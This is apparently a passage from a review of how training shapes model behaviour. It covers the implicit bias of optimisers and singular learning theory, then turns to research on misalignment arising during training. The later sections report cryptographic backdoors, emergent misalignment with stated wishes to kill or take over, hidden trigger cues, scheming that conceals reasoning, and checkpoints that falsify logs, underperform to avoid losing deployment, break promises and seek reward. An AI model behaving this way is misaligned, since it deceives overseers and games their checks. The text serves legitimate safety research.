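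Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied what happens if training doesn't adjust $w_1$ and $w_2$ directly. In their diagonal linear network, each is a difference of squares, $w_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$, and training adjusts the $p$'s and $q$'s, which all start at the same value $\alpha$. The network can still represent exactly the same functions. But among all the solutions that fit, training with tiny steps now picks the one that minimises

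$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

When $\alpha$ is large, this is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When $\alpha$ is very small, it behaves like the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. For the example above, the formula gives:

| Starting value $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Prediction for the new input (0, 1) |
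|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Very large | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All these models have zero training loss, and they disagree about an input on which the training data are silent.

This happens because each $p$ grows in proportion to its own size, and the $p$ for the first input grows at twice the rate of the second. At $\alpha = 0.01$, $p_1^2$ starts at 0.0001 and has to grow about 10,000-fold before the model fits. In that time, $p_2^2$ grows only about 100-fold, to 0.01, because its rate is half as large. When the $p$'s start large, they hardly change relative to their size, so their growth doesn't compound and the weights move in the ratio 2 to 1.

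Neither answer is right in general, but a small start is far better if only a few of many inputs matter. With $d$ inputs of which $r$ matter, the small-start solution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $r \log d$, while the large-start solution needs a number proportional to $d$. But Woodworth and colleagues found that the starting value may have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse limit, so real networks are probably often somewhere between the two solutions. The image classifiers in which Das and colleagues found lasting effects of initial scale are too complicated for this formula, but the diagonal network shows how such an effect can persist even after a network fits its training data perfectly.

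### How pretraining changes the bias of fine-tuning

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this analysis to two stages of training. Their network has separate weights in its first and second layers. After pretraining, they keep what the first layer has learned, reset the second, and train on a new task. Fine-tuning then follows a formula of the same kind as Woodworth's, except that each input $i$ now has its own effective starting scale. If the second layer resets to zero, that scale is proportional to

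$$\kappa_i = 2c(1+r)\left(1+\sqrt{1+\left(w_i^{\text{pre}}/c\right)^2}\right)$$

Here $w_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the coefficient the network learned for input $i$ in pretraining, and $c$ is the overall scale of the original initial weights. $r$ measures how that scale was divided between the layers, from −1 (all in the second) to 1 (all in the first). Inputs that mattered in pretraining have an initial advantage in later training.

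The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that pretraining taught the network the coefficients (0, 1), that $c$ is 0.001, and that fine-tuning uses the same single example as before. If the two layers started out equal, fine-tuning ends at about (0.02, 1.97), because the second input's larger starting coefficient outweighs its slower growth. If the first layer's weights started a thousand times smaller than the second's, fine-tuning ends at about (0.99, 0.02). As with Kim's two-weight model, the two pretrained models computed the same function and differed only in their weights, yet after fine-tuning on the same example they predict 1.97 and 0.02 for the new input (0, 1).

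Anguita and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning involves a trade-off between favouring sparse solutions and reusing what pretraining learned. The penalty that fine-tuning implicitly puts on a coefficient scales with the coefficient's size raised to a power between 1 (which favours sparse solutions) and 2 (which doesn't). It also scales with the size of the pretrained coefficient raised to a power between 0 (no reuse) and −1 (strong reuse). The two powers must add up to at least 1, so the strongest reuse rules out any preference for sparsity. An intermediate setting gives some of both, which helps when the new task needs only a few of the pretrained features.

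They tested the idea on ResNet-18, which they pretrained on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned on two more, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. As predicted, starting the early layers at a smaller scale improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and starting the whole network at a larger scale reduced it. The effect of the early layers' scale wasn't perfectly regular, and the experiment didn't control how many features the two tasks shared. So the theory seems to identify quantities that matter in real networks, but it doesn't predict the size of their effects.

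### What finite steps do

The exact results so far concern gradient flow, the path that the weights would follow if each step were infinitely small. Real steps are finite, and this changes which solution training reaches. As the weights move downhill, the gradient usually changes, but a finite step uses the gradient from its starting point all the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the resulting error. To a good approximation, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ follows gradient flow on a different loss:

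$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

A single weight with $L = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\eta = 0.1$ illustrates this. Starting from $\theta = 1$, one step of gradient descent gives 0.9. Gradient flow for the same length of time gives 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss.

The extra term penalises steep regions of the loss, and researchers call this implicit regularisation because no developer added the term. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't make a perfect solution any worse. It does change the path training takes, and when many perfect solutions exist, a different path can end at a different one. In a toy model with output $abx$, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller weights. In image classifiers, larger learning rates were associated with flatter solutions and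 better test accuracy. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also improved test accuracy, which suggests that the penalty itself helps.

Barrett and Dherin's theory covers only training on the full dataset at each step. For random batches, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a second penalty. If one pass through the data has $m$ batches with losses $L_k$, then the average path over all orders of the batches approximately follows

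$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla L_k - \nabla L\rVert^2$$

The last term is large where gradients from different batches point in different directions. For small batches, the total penalty is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation requires $m\eta$ to be small, which is an extreme approximation for a large dataset.

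The penalty also depends on the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives the correction for Adam and finds that it involves a different measure of the gradient, the sum of its components' absolute values, and typically works against reducing it. Developers who train with Adam therefore can't assume that a larger learning rate gives the benefit Barrett and Dherin described.

A more serious problem arises even for plain gradient descent. Let the loss along one direction be $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 250, that factor is −1.5, so $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. This suggests that the curvature should either stay below this limit or training should diverge.

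*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes an image model trained at this learning rate. Its sharpness (the curvature in the steepest direction) rose to 200 around step 2,900, at which point the weights began to oscillate and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200 and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated, but the loss fell over the long run. The oscillation causes the fall in sharpness because the gradient, averaged over the swings, contains a term that pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

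Neural networks spend much of their training in this state, which researchers call the edge of stability. Barrett and Dherin's correction fails there, so Cohen and colleagues replaced it with an equation for the average path, called the central flow. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) interprets the central flow as gradient flow constrained to the region where sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Doubling the learning rate halves this limit, so the learning rate restricts which solutions training can settle on.

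Central flows accurately predicted the smoothed training curves of several practical architectures. Cohen and colleagues derived them informally for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the gradient descent flow as a formal limit. These results all assume that every step uses the whole dataset, and nobody has an equally good equation for random batches.

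### Whether batch noise matters

Many researchers have credited the randomness of batches with steering training towards better solutions. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on the same examples many times, while language models are typically trained on most of their text only once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations for two image classifiers and a small GPT-2 language model.

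With repeated data, small batches eventually gave a lower loss on new examples than large ones, as earlier studies had found. With fresh data, the advantage disappeared. After the same number of steps, runs with larger batches always did better. (They had also processed more data by then, so this doesn't mean that large batches are a better use of computing power.)

This result alone could mean that large batches lead to a different, better solution. To test this, Vyas and colleagues switched a model from small batches to large ones partway through training. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve, shifted in time, as that of a model trained with large batches from the start. Once the noise was equal, the two models also made similar predictions. Vyas and colleagues conclude that in single-pass training, small batches take noisy steps along the same "golden path"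 that noiseless gradient descent would follow.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) applies this finding to language model pretraining, which usually makes one pass over the data. The finding doesn't carry over to stages that repeat their data, as fine-tuning often does. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge toy problems in which the hypothesis is false. And models that make similar predictions on ordinary data could still differ on unusual inputs, as Juneja and colleagues found for BERT models with different seeds.

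In solvable networks, batch noise changes the final solution in some cases but not others. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added batch noise to the kind of deep linear network Saxe studied. The network still learned its patterns in order of strength, but more slowly. The noise along each pattern peaked before the network had fully learned it, then faded, so noise can be used to tell which pattern is being learned without changing the result. But Corlouer and colleagues also cite a proof that in diagonal networks, noise makes the solution sparser than gradient flow would. In the example above, that would move the prediction for (0, 1) towards 0.

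Smith's penalty may exist but be too weak to matter when the data are fresh, which would make it compatible with Vyas's experiments. This is a guess, and *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists the role of batch noise as an open question.

### Same data, different optimiser

The choice of optimiser has clearer effects. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, trains language models faster than Adam. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied how this speed affects the solution that training reaches.

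Muon works on whole weight matrices. It splits each update into patterns, much as Saxe did with the data, and makes them all equally large. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon therefore makes every pattern grow at the same speed until it reaches its correct strength, which removes the simplicity bias. With $s = 3$ and $s = 1$ and the same start of 0.001, the weak pattern now reaches half strength first, after 0.68 units of time compared with 1.19 for the strong one. (These units aren't comparable with $\tau$.)

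Dragutinović and colleagues then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose position also revealed the answer. When the digit and the pixel conflicted, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon on the same images mostly followed the pixel. Simplicity bias helps when the pattern developers want is the stronger one. When the pixel was bright enough, however, it became the stronger pattern, so SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

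Two further tasks had a shared structure that a network might or might not learn. In the first, a network had seven sources of input and seven of output, all of which used the same rule. Training covered 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. Both optimisers fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also handled the other 35. The network trained with the simplified Muon had apparently memorised each combination separately.

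In the second task, a small transformer had to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards, and of 1 and 3 backwards. The model trained with SGD could also count backwards in twos almost as well as forwards, but the model trained with Muon did this poorly.

The researchers chose these toy tasks to expose a weakness. Nobody has made the same comparison in a large language model, partly because plain SGD is too unstable to train one. A more realistic comparison would be between Muon and Adam, but Adam also differs from SGD. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that on a task with clustered data, gradient descent found a straight boundary between two classes, while Adam found a curved one that was closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on several datasets with misleading shortcuts. That fits the bright-pixel result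 if the shortcuts in those datasets were the strong patterns.

A classifier's margin is how clearly it gets its hardest training example right, relative to the size of its weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that long training with gradient descent, Adam or Muon tends to maximise a margin, but the relevant measure of weight size differs. For gradient descent, it is the root of the sum of the squared weights. For Adam, it is the largest single weight, and for Muon, it is a norm that treats each weight matrix as a unit.

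Gradient descent and Adam can produce different classifiers even from a single training example. Suppose a linear classifier has to give the input (2, 1) a positive score. Gradient descent ends with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and Adam ends with equal weights. The two classifiers then put the new input (−1, 1.5) in opposite classes, because weights of (2, 1) give it a score of −0.5 and weights of (1, 1) give it +0.5. The theorems describe the limit of training and hold only under conditions such as a decreasing learning rate. Real training may never get close to that limit.

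### Singular learning theory

All these results concern a particular optimiser. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the loss surface instead. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights rather than choosing one, with higher probabilities for sets that fit the data better.

Take a region of parameter space around one solution. After $n$ examples, its free energy is approximately

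$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

and its total probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the region with the lowest free energy wins. $L$ is the average loss per example at the solution. $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. More exactly, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

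If the loss near a solution is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, both weights affect it, the settings with loss at most $\varepsilon$ fill a circle of area $\pi\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $\theta_1^2$, the second weight has no effect and $\lambda$ is ½. In general, $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of weights (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Neural networks are so redundant that this number can be far below the actual number of weights.

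Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while another has a lower loss of 0.09 but a higher coefficient of 20.

| Examples | Free energy of the simple region | Free energy of the complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 |

With few examples, the simple region is more probable despite its higher loss. The complex region becomes more probable at about 14,400 examples. At 14,000, the simple region is still about 25 times as probable as the complex one, but at 15,000 the complex region is about 320 times as probable as the simple one. In the theory, this abrupt change is a phase transition. When two regions have the same loss, the one with the smaller coefficient is more probable at every sample size, which is this theory's version of simplicity bias.

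"Simple" has meant three things so far: few patterns in Saxe's network, few non-zero coefficients in Woodworth's, and a small $\lambda$ here. Hubinger's low-path-dependence argument for deception relies on a fourth meaning, that a goal has a short description. This might be related to one of the other three, but nobody has shown that it is.

To estimate $\lambda$ for a checkpoint, researchers sample many weight settings near it and measure how much the loss rises. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in the estimate during training have coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. The clearest example is a network studied by Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network must represent several features in two dimensions, and some of its candidate solutions arrange the features as regular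 polygons. The same polygon solutions governed both Bayesian learning and SGD, and in both cases learning went from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme based on this idea. It would explain a trained network as the product of a series of phase transitions, each adding some structure, much as biologists explain an animal by studying how its embryo develops. If enough structure forms this way, researchers would know which checkpoints to examine, and developers might be able to stop a run when an unwanted structure begins to form.

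Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually, or so frequent that they don't narrow the search. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the whole. The crosscoder results of Ge and colleagues give some support to the first worry, since some of the features they followed formed gradually, though others formed abruptly.

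### Whether a theory of Bayesian learning applies to SGD

The main objection is that nobody trains networks by Bayesian inference. In a review of the programme, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, and that the theory doesn't explain how it relates to SGD or what is special about architectures such as transformers. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), which promoted the theory as a foundation for deep learning, had already listed the relation to SGD as an open problem.

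Bayesian learning differs from a training run in two ways. In the free-energy formula, transitions happen as the number of examples grows, while a training run can go through stages on a fixed dataset as the number of steps grows. Bayesian learning also has no starting point, only a prior, which gives each weight setting a probability before any data. In the diagonal network, the starting point determined which solution training reached.

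SGD would roughly sample from the Bayesian distribution if its noise were equally strong in all directions and everywhere in parameter space, and if the loss had no flat directions. Neither condition holds. Corlouer and colleagues note that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction, whereas a Bayesian learner would not.

Hoogland and colleagues reply that both kinds of learning depend on the same loss surface, so their transitions should be related even if they aren't identical. The polygon results support this, but only in a network small enough to check by hand. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link to stages in SGD conjectural. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) confirmed some of the theory's predictions in several more toy networks but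 found deviations from others.

Other work tries to prove a connection. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added random noise drifts towards more degenerate solutions, where more directions are flat, and that the drift gets stronger as it nears them. The theory also favours such solutions, but this result is for artificial noise rather than the noise from random batches. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD itself and concludes that it ends up with roughly the Bayesian distribution, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. If that is right, free energy and accessibility would both help predict where SGD goes.

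Supporters have also made the theory less ambitious. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, but defends the theory as a useful guide to how structure develops. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. This mostly avoids the objection, because the theory then describes the surroundings of each point on SGD's path without assuming anything about how SGD got there. However, $\lambda$ then only measures a checkpoint that already exists, and predicting which region training will enter next requires another theory.

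## Misalignment and other safety-relevant properties during training

No theory can yet predict when a large model will develop a dangerous property during training, so researchers have to test checkpoints and run experiments. Most of the evidence on misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developers intended) shows when the misalignment appeared, but not why. A few studies also identify a cause, by comparing models trained with and without the suspected cause.

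### The argument from undetectable behaviours

A finished model could contain a harmful behaviour that no practical examination of its weights would reveal. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this is possible for some simple networks. Whoever trains the network can plant a backdoor that lets them change its answer by slightly and secretly altering the input. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored weights from clean ones.

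If ordinary training ever produced a behaviour that was equally well hidden, studying the final weights would not help. But gradient descent would have produced it through many small updates, so a developer who had saved checkpoints along the way might recognise the behaviour in one where it was only partly formed.

This argument describes a method that has not been demonstrated, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that gradient descent could produce such a behaviour without anyone intending it. Goldwasser's backdoors depend on a secret that the attacker chooses, and it is unclear why training would create one. A deceptively aligned model would have a reason to hide its goal, but that doesn't make the goal cryptographically undetectable.

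The argument also assumes that the behaviour is easier to recognise while it is forming. A counterexample is one of Goldwasser's constructions, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network and then trains it honestly, so the training steps contain nothing unusual.

Researchers would also have to examine the right training steps. Saving two-byte weights at every step of a run as long as Pythia's would take about 2 petabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, a thousand times as much as saving 154 checkpoints. Developers could save fewer checkpoints and replay the steps between them, but only if the replay was nearly exact.

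A weaker version of the argument doesn't rely on cryptography. It assumes only that a behaviour can be visible in the middle of training and hard to see at the end. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access to AI companies' systems as employees have. One reason it gives is scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocuously. An evaluator who tests only the released model would miss them.

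### When emergent misalignment appears

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, though the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It raises the question of which inductive biases led the model to change more broadly, when it could have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same.

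In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the training step at which misalignment appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS), with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run made one pass through the data, which took about 40 steps. The paper gives the checkpoint spacing as five steps, but the steps it reports are all multiples of four.

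To measure misalignment, they had each model complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). They also trained every model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, and compared the average scores at each checkpoint $t$:

$$\Delta_t = \bar s_{\text{secure}}(t) - \bar s_{\text{insecure}}(t)$$

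They counted a model as misaligned if this difference was statistically significant. The two versions differ in the kind of code they learned from, so $\Delta$ measures the effect of the insecure code rather than of fine-tuning in general.

Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did with one seed, and seven did with neither. For each misaligned run, the table gives the last checkpoint (out of 40 steps) that showed no significant difference, and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

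| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not misaligned | Step 28, 87.2% learned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not misaligned | Step 32, all learned |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 96.6% learned | Step 12, 75.1% learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Not misaligned | Step 36, 98.5% learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93.3% learned | Step 8, all learned |

On average, 93% of the task learning came before any detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training early enough to avoid the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Arnold and Lörch that found a similar order, in which changes in style and persona peaked before alignment degraded.

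The result is useful, but "clean" here means only that 720 completions showed no significant difference, which could have missed a small effect. The right step to stop at also varies between seeds. Step 24 was safe in the first Qwen3-235B run, but a developer who stopped there in the second would have stopped too late. The paper presents early stopping as working across all four model families, but no GPT-OSS model became misaligned, so the evidence covers only three.

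The checkpoints don't establish the explanation that the word "overtrained" suggests. Each run saw every example only once, so the misalignment did not come from repeating the data. It could have come from the additional insecure examples, or from the weights moving further in a direction that the early examples had already set. The task score may also have reached its ceiling while the model was still learning the task in ways the score could not measure. Branching from step 8 and continuing on secure code would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment identifies insecure code as a cause and shows when the misalignment appeared, but does not explain the delay.

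GPT-4o's checkpoints aren't available to outsiders, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate changes the training recipe itself, but its effect may be similar to stopping early, since the weights move less in total in both cases.

### Locating the change inside the model

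Several groups have looked for emergent misalignment in weights and activations, mostly in smaller models. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Giordani and colleagues found that the activations of misaligned models vary along nearly the same direction that represents alignment in the base model (cosine similarity 0.90). That could explain why narrow training has such broad effects, since a change along one direction would affect answers on every subject. Arturi and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning change the weights along the same few directions.

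Fierro and Roger turned this idea into a measurement that developers can make during training. If $d$ is a direction in parameter space associated with misalignment, the similarity between it and the change in the weights so far is

$$c_t = \frac{(\theta_t-\theta_0)\cdot d}{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A rise in $c_t$ can reveal emergent misalignment without any test of the model's answers. But the method requires a known direction, and the evidence so far comes only from models with about 7 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect of insecure code in models of that size.

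These similarities show where the change is, but not that it causes the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They used sparse dictionaries to find unwanted concepts and limit their role during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment fell about tenfold in the two models they tried, so the concepts they chose seem to be part of how it develops, at least in those models.

### Clean scores and hidden triggers

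A checkpoint that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen after three remedies that appear to remove emergent misalignment.

Diluting the bad data, the simplest remedy, can leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble that data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when the model was asked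 to format its answers as a Python string, and was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with higher rates.

They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations, roughly as a developer might after discovering a problem. These models could pass the standard tests and still be misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. The instruction then triggered misalignment, as did harmless prompts with a similar form.

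Dubiński and colleagues varied the training data and the prompts, so their experiments show that the bad examples cause the hidden behaviour and that the cues trigger it. They did not test early stopping, so their results apply to Schreiber and Goldstein's clean checkpoints only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because a checkpoint from step 8 has already been trained on 1,024 examples of insecure code, with no benign data mixed in.

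Schreiber and Goldstein provide some direct evidence by trying adversarial prompts on early-stopped models. Under these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as the version trained on secure code, which is reassuring. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. So for Qwen3-235B, the last clean checkpoint shows when misbehaviour on ordinary prompts began, but the underlying change may have happened earlier.

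### Reinforcement learning and delayed appearances

Dates are even harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour shapes its later training data. Suppose a model uses strategy A with probability $p$ and strategy B otherwise, and A earns $D$ more reward on average. If a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, following the gradient of the average reward gives

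$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A strategy that the model rarely tries therefore spreads very slowly at first. With $D = 1$, going from 0.1% to 1% takes 905 units of time, from 1% to 50% takes 108, and from 50% to 90% takes 13. The reward favours A equally throughout, but anyone testing the checkpoints would see A appear late and suddenly, and might look for a change in training at that point when there was none.

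Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team took a model straight from pretraining and fine-tuned it on Gemini's usual mixture. This kind of branch can show that a later stage isn't necessary for a property, but it can't show how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed. Reinforcement learning might also have produced the same property if fine-tuning hadn't. Google DeepMind warns against assuming that the result holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

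### Checkpoints that reasoned about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives a clear example of a tendency that grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers examined checkpoints from part of the run that produced the o3 model, before any safety training. They counted how often the model reasoned in writing about how someone might be grading, rewarding or monitoring it when the scenario didn't bring this up. They call such reasoning metagaming.

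On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a run that included no alignment training. That share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, so a keyword search based on early checkpoints would have undercounted the later cases.

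In a test where the model had to submit survey answers and then give a copy to a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased, but the overall rate of misaligned actions did not change. A developer who looked only at actions would have missed this increase.

OpenAI has seen verbalised metagaming increase in more recent runs too, so the rise in o3 was probably not a one-off. Schoen, who worked on the study, also describes a toy environment in which the model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as training continued. But these results show only when the change happened, because nobody reran the training with a different reward or different tasks to see whether it would still occur.

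What happened between the late reinforcement learning checkpoint and the released o3 depended on the test:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

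On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%). The log test is the best available example of the weaker argument for examining training, because only the earlier checkpoint shows how common the reasoning and the behaviour had been. The released model looks almost free of both. OpenAI could not yet tell whether safety training had taught the model to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing the reasoning down.

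### Measuring reward-seeking at four checkpoints

A model's statements about graders may not reflect what drives its actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes.

The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour, and said that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The two copies should behave the same if the model ignores both parties, and in opposite ways if it follows the grader. Describing only the grader's preference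 had not worked in early trials, because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

If $R_1$ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour that its grader rewards, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy shows that same behaviour, the measure is the gap in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The method mostly worked on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

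They then applied it to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning run, again without safety training. The tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set up conflicts between pairs of four parties, namely the grader, leadership, users and an invented EU law. With three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

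Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make the model much more dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promises, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late in training.

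At each checkpoint, the researchers changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed in response, which shows that the belief affects the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what in the training run increased reward-seeking between the early and late checkpoints. It could have been the graders, the tasks, the growth in general ability or a combination of these.

Another of their comparisons does vary the training. It uses versions of two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their tests (reward hacking). On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. So training on reward hacking can increase reward-seeking. This may not be what happened in o3, because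 OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the part of the run it studied.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

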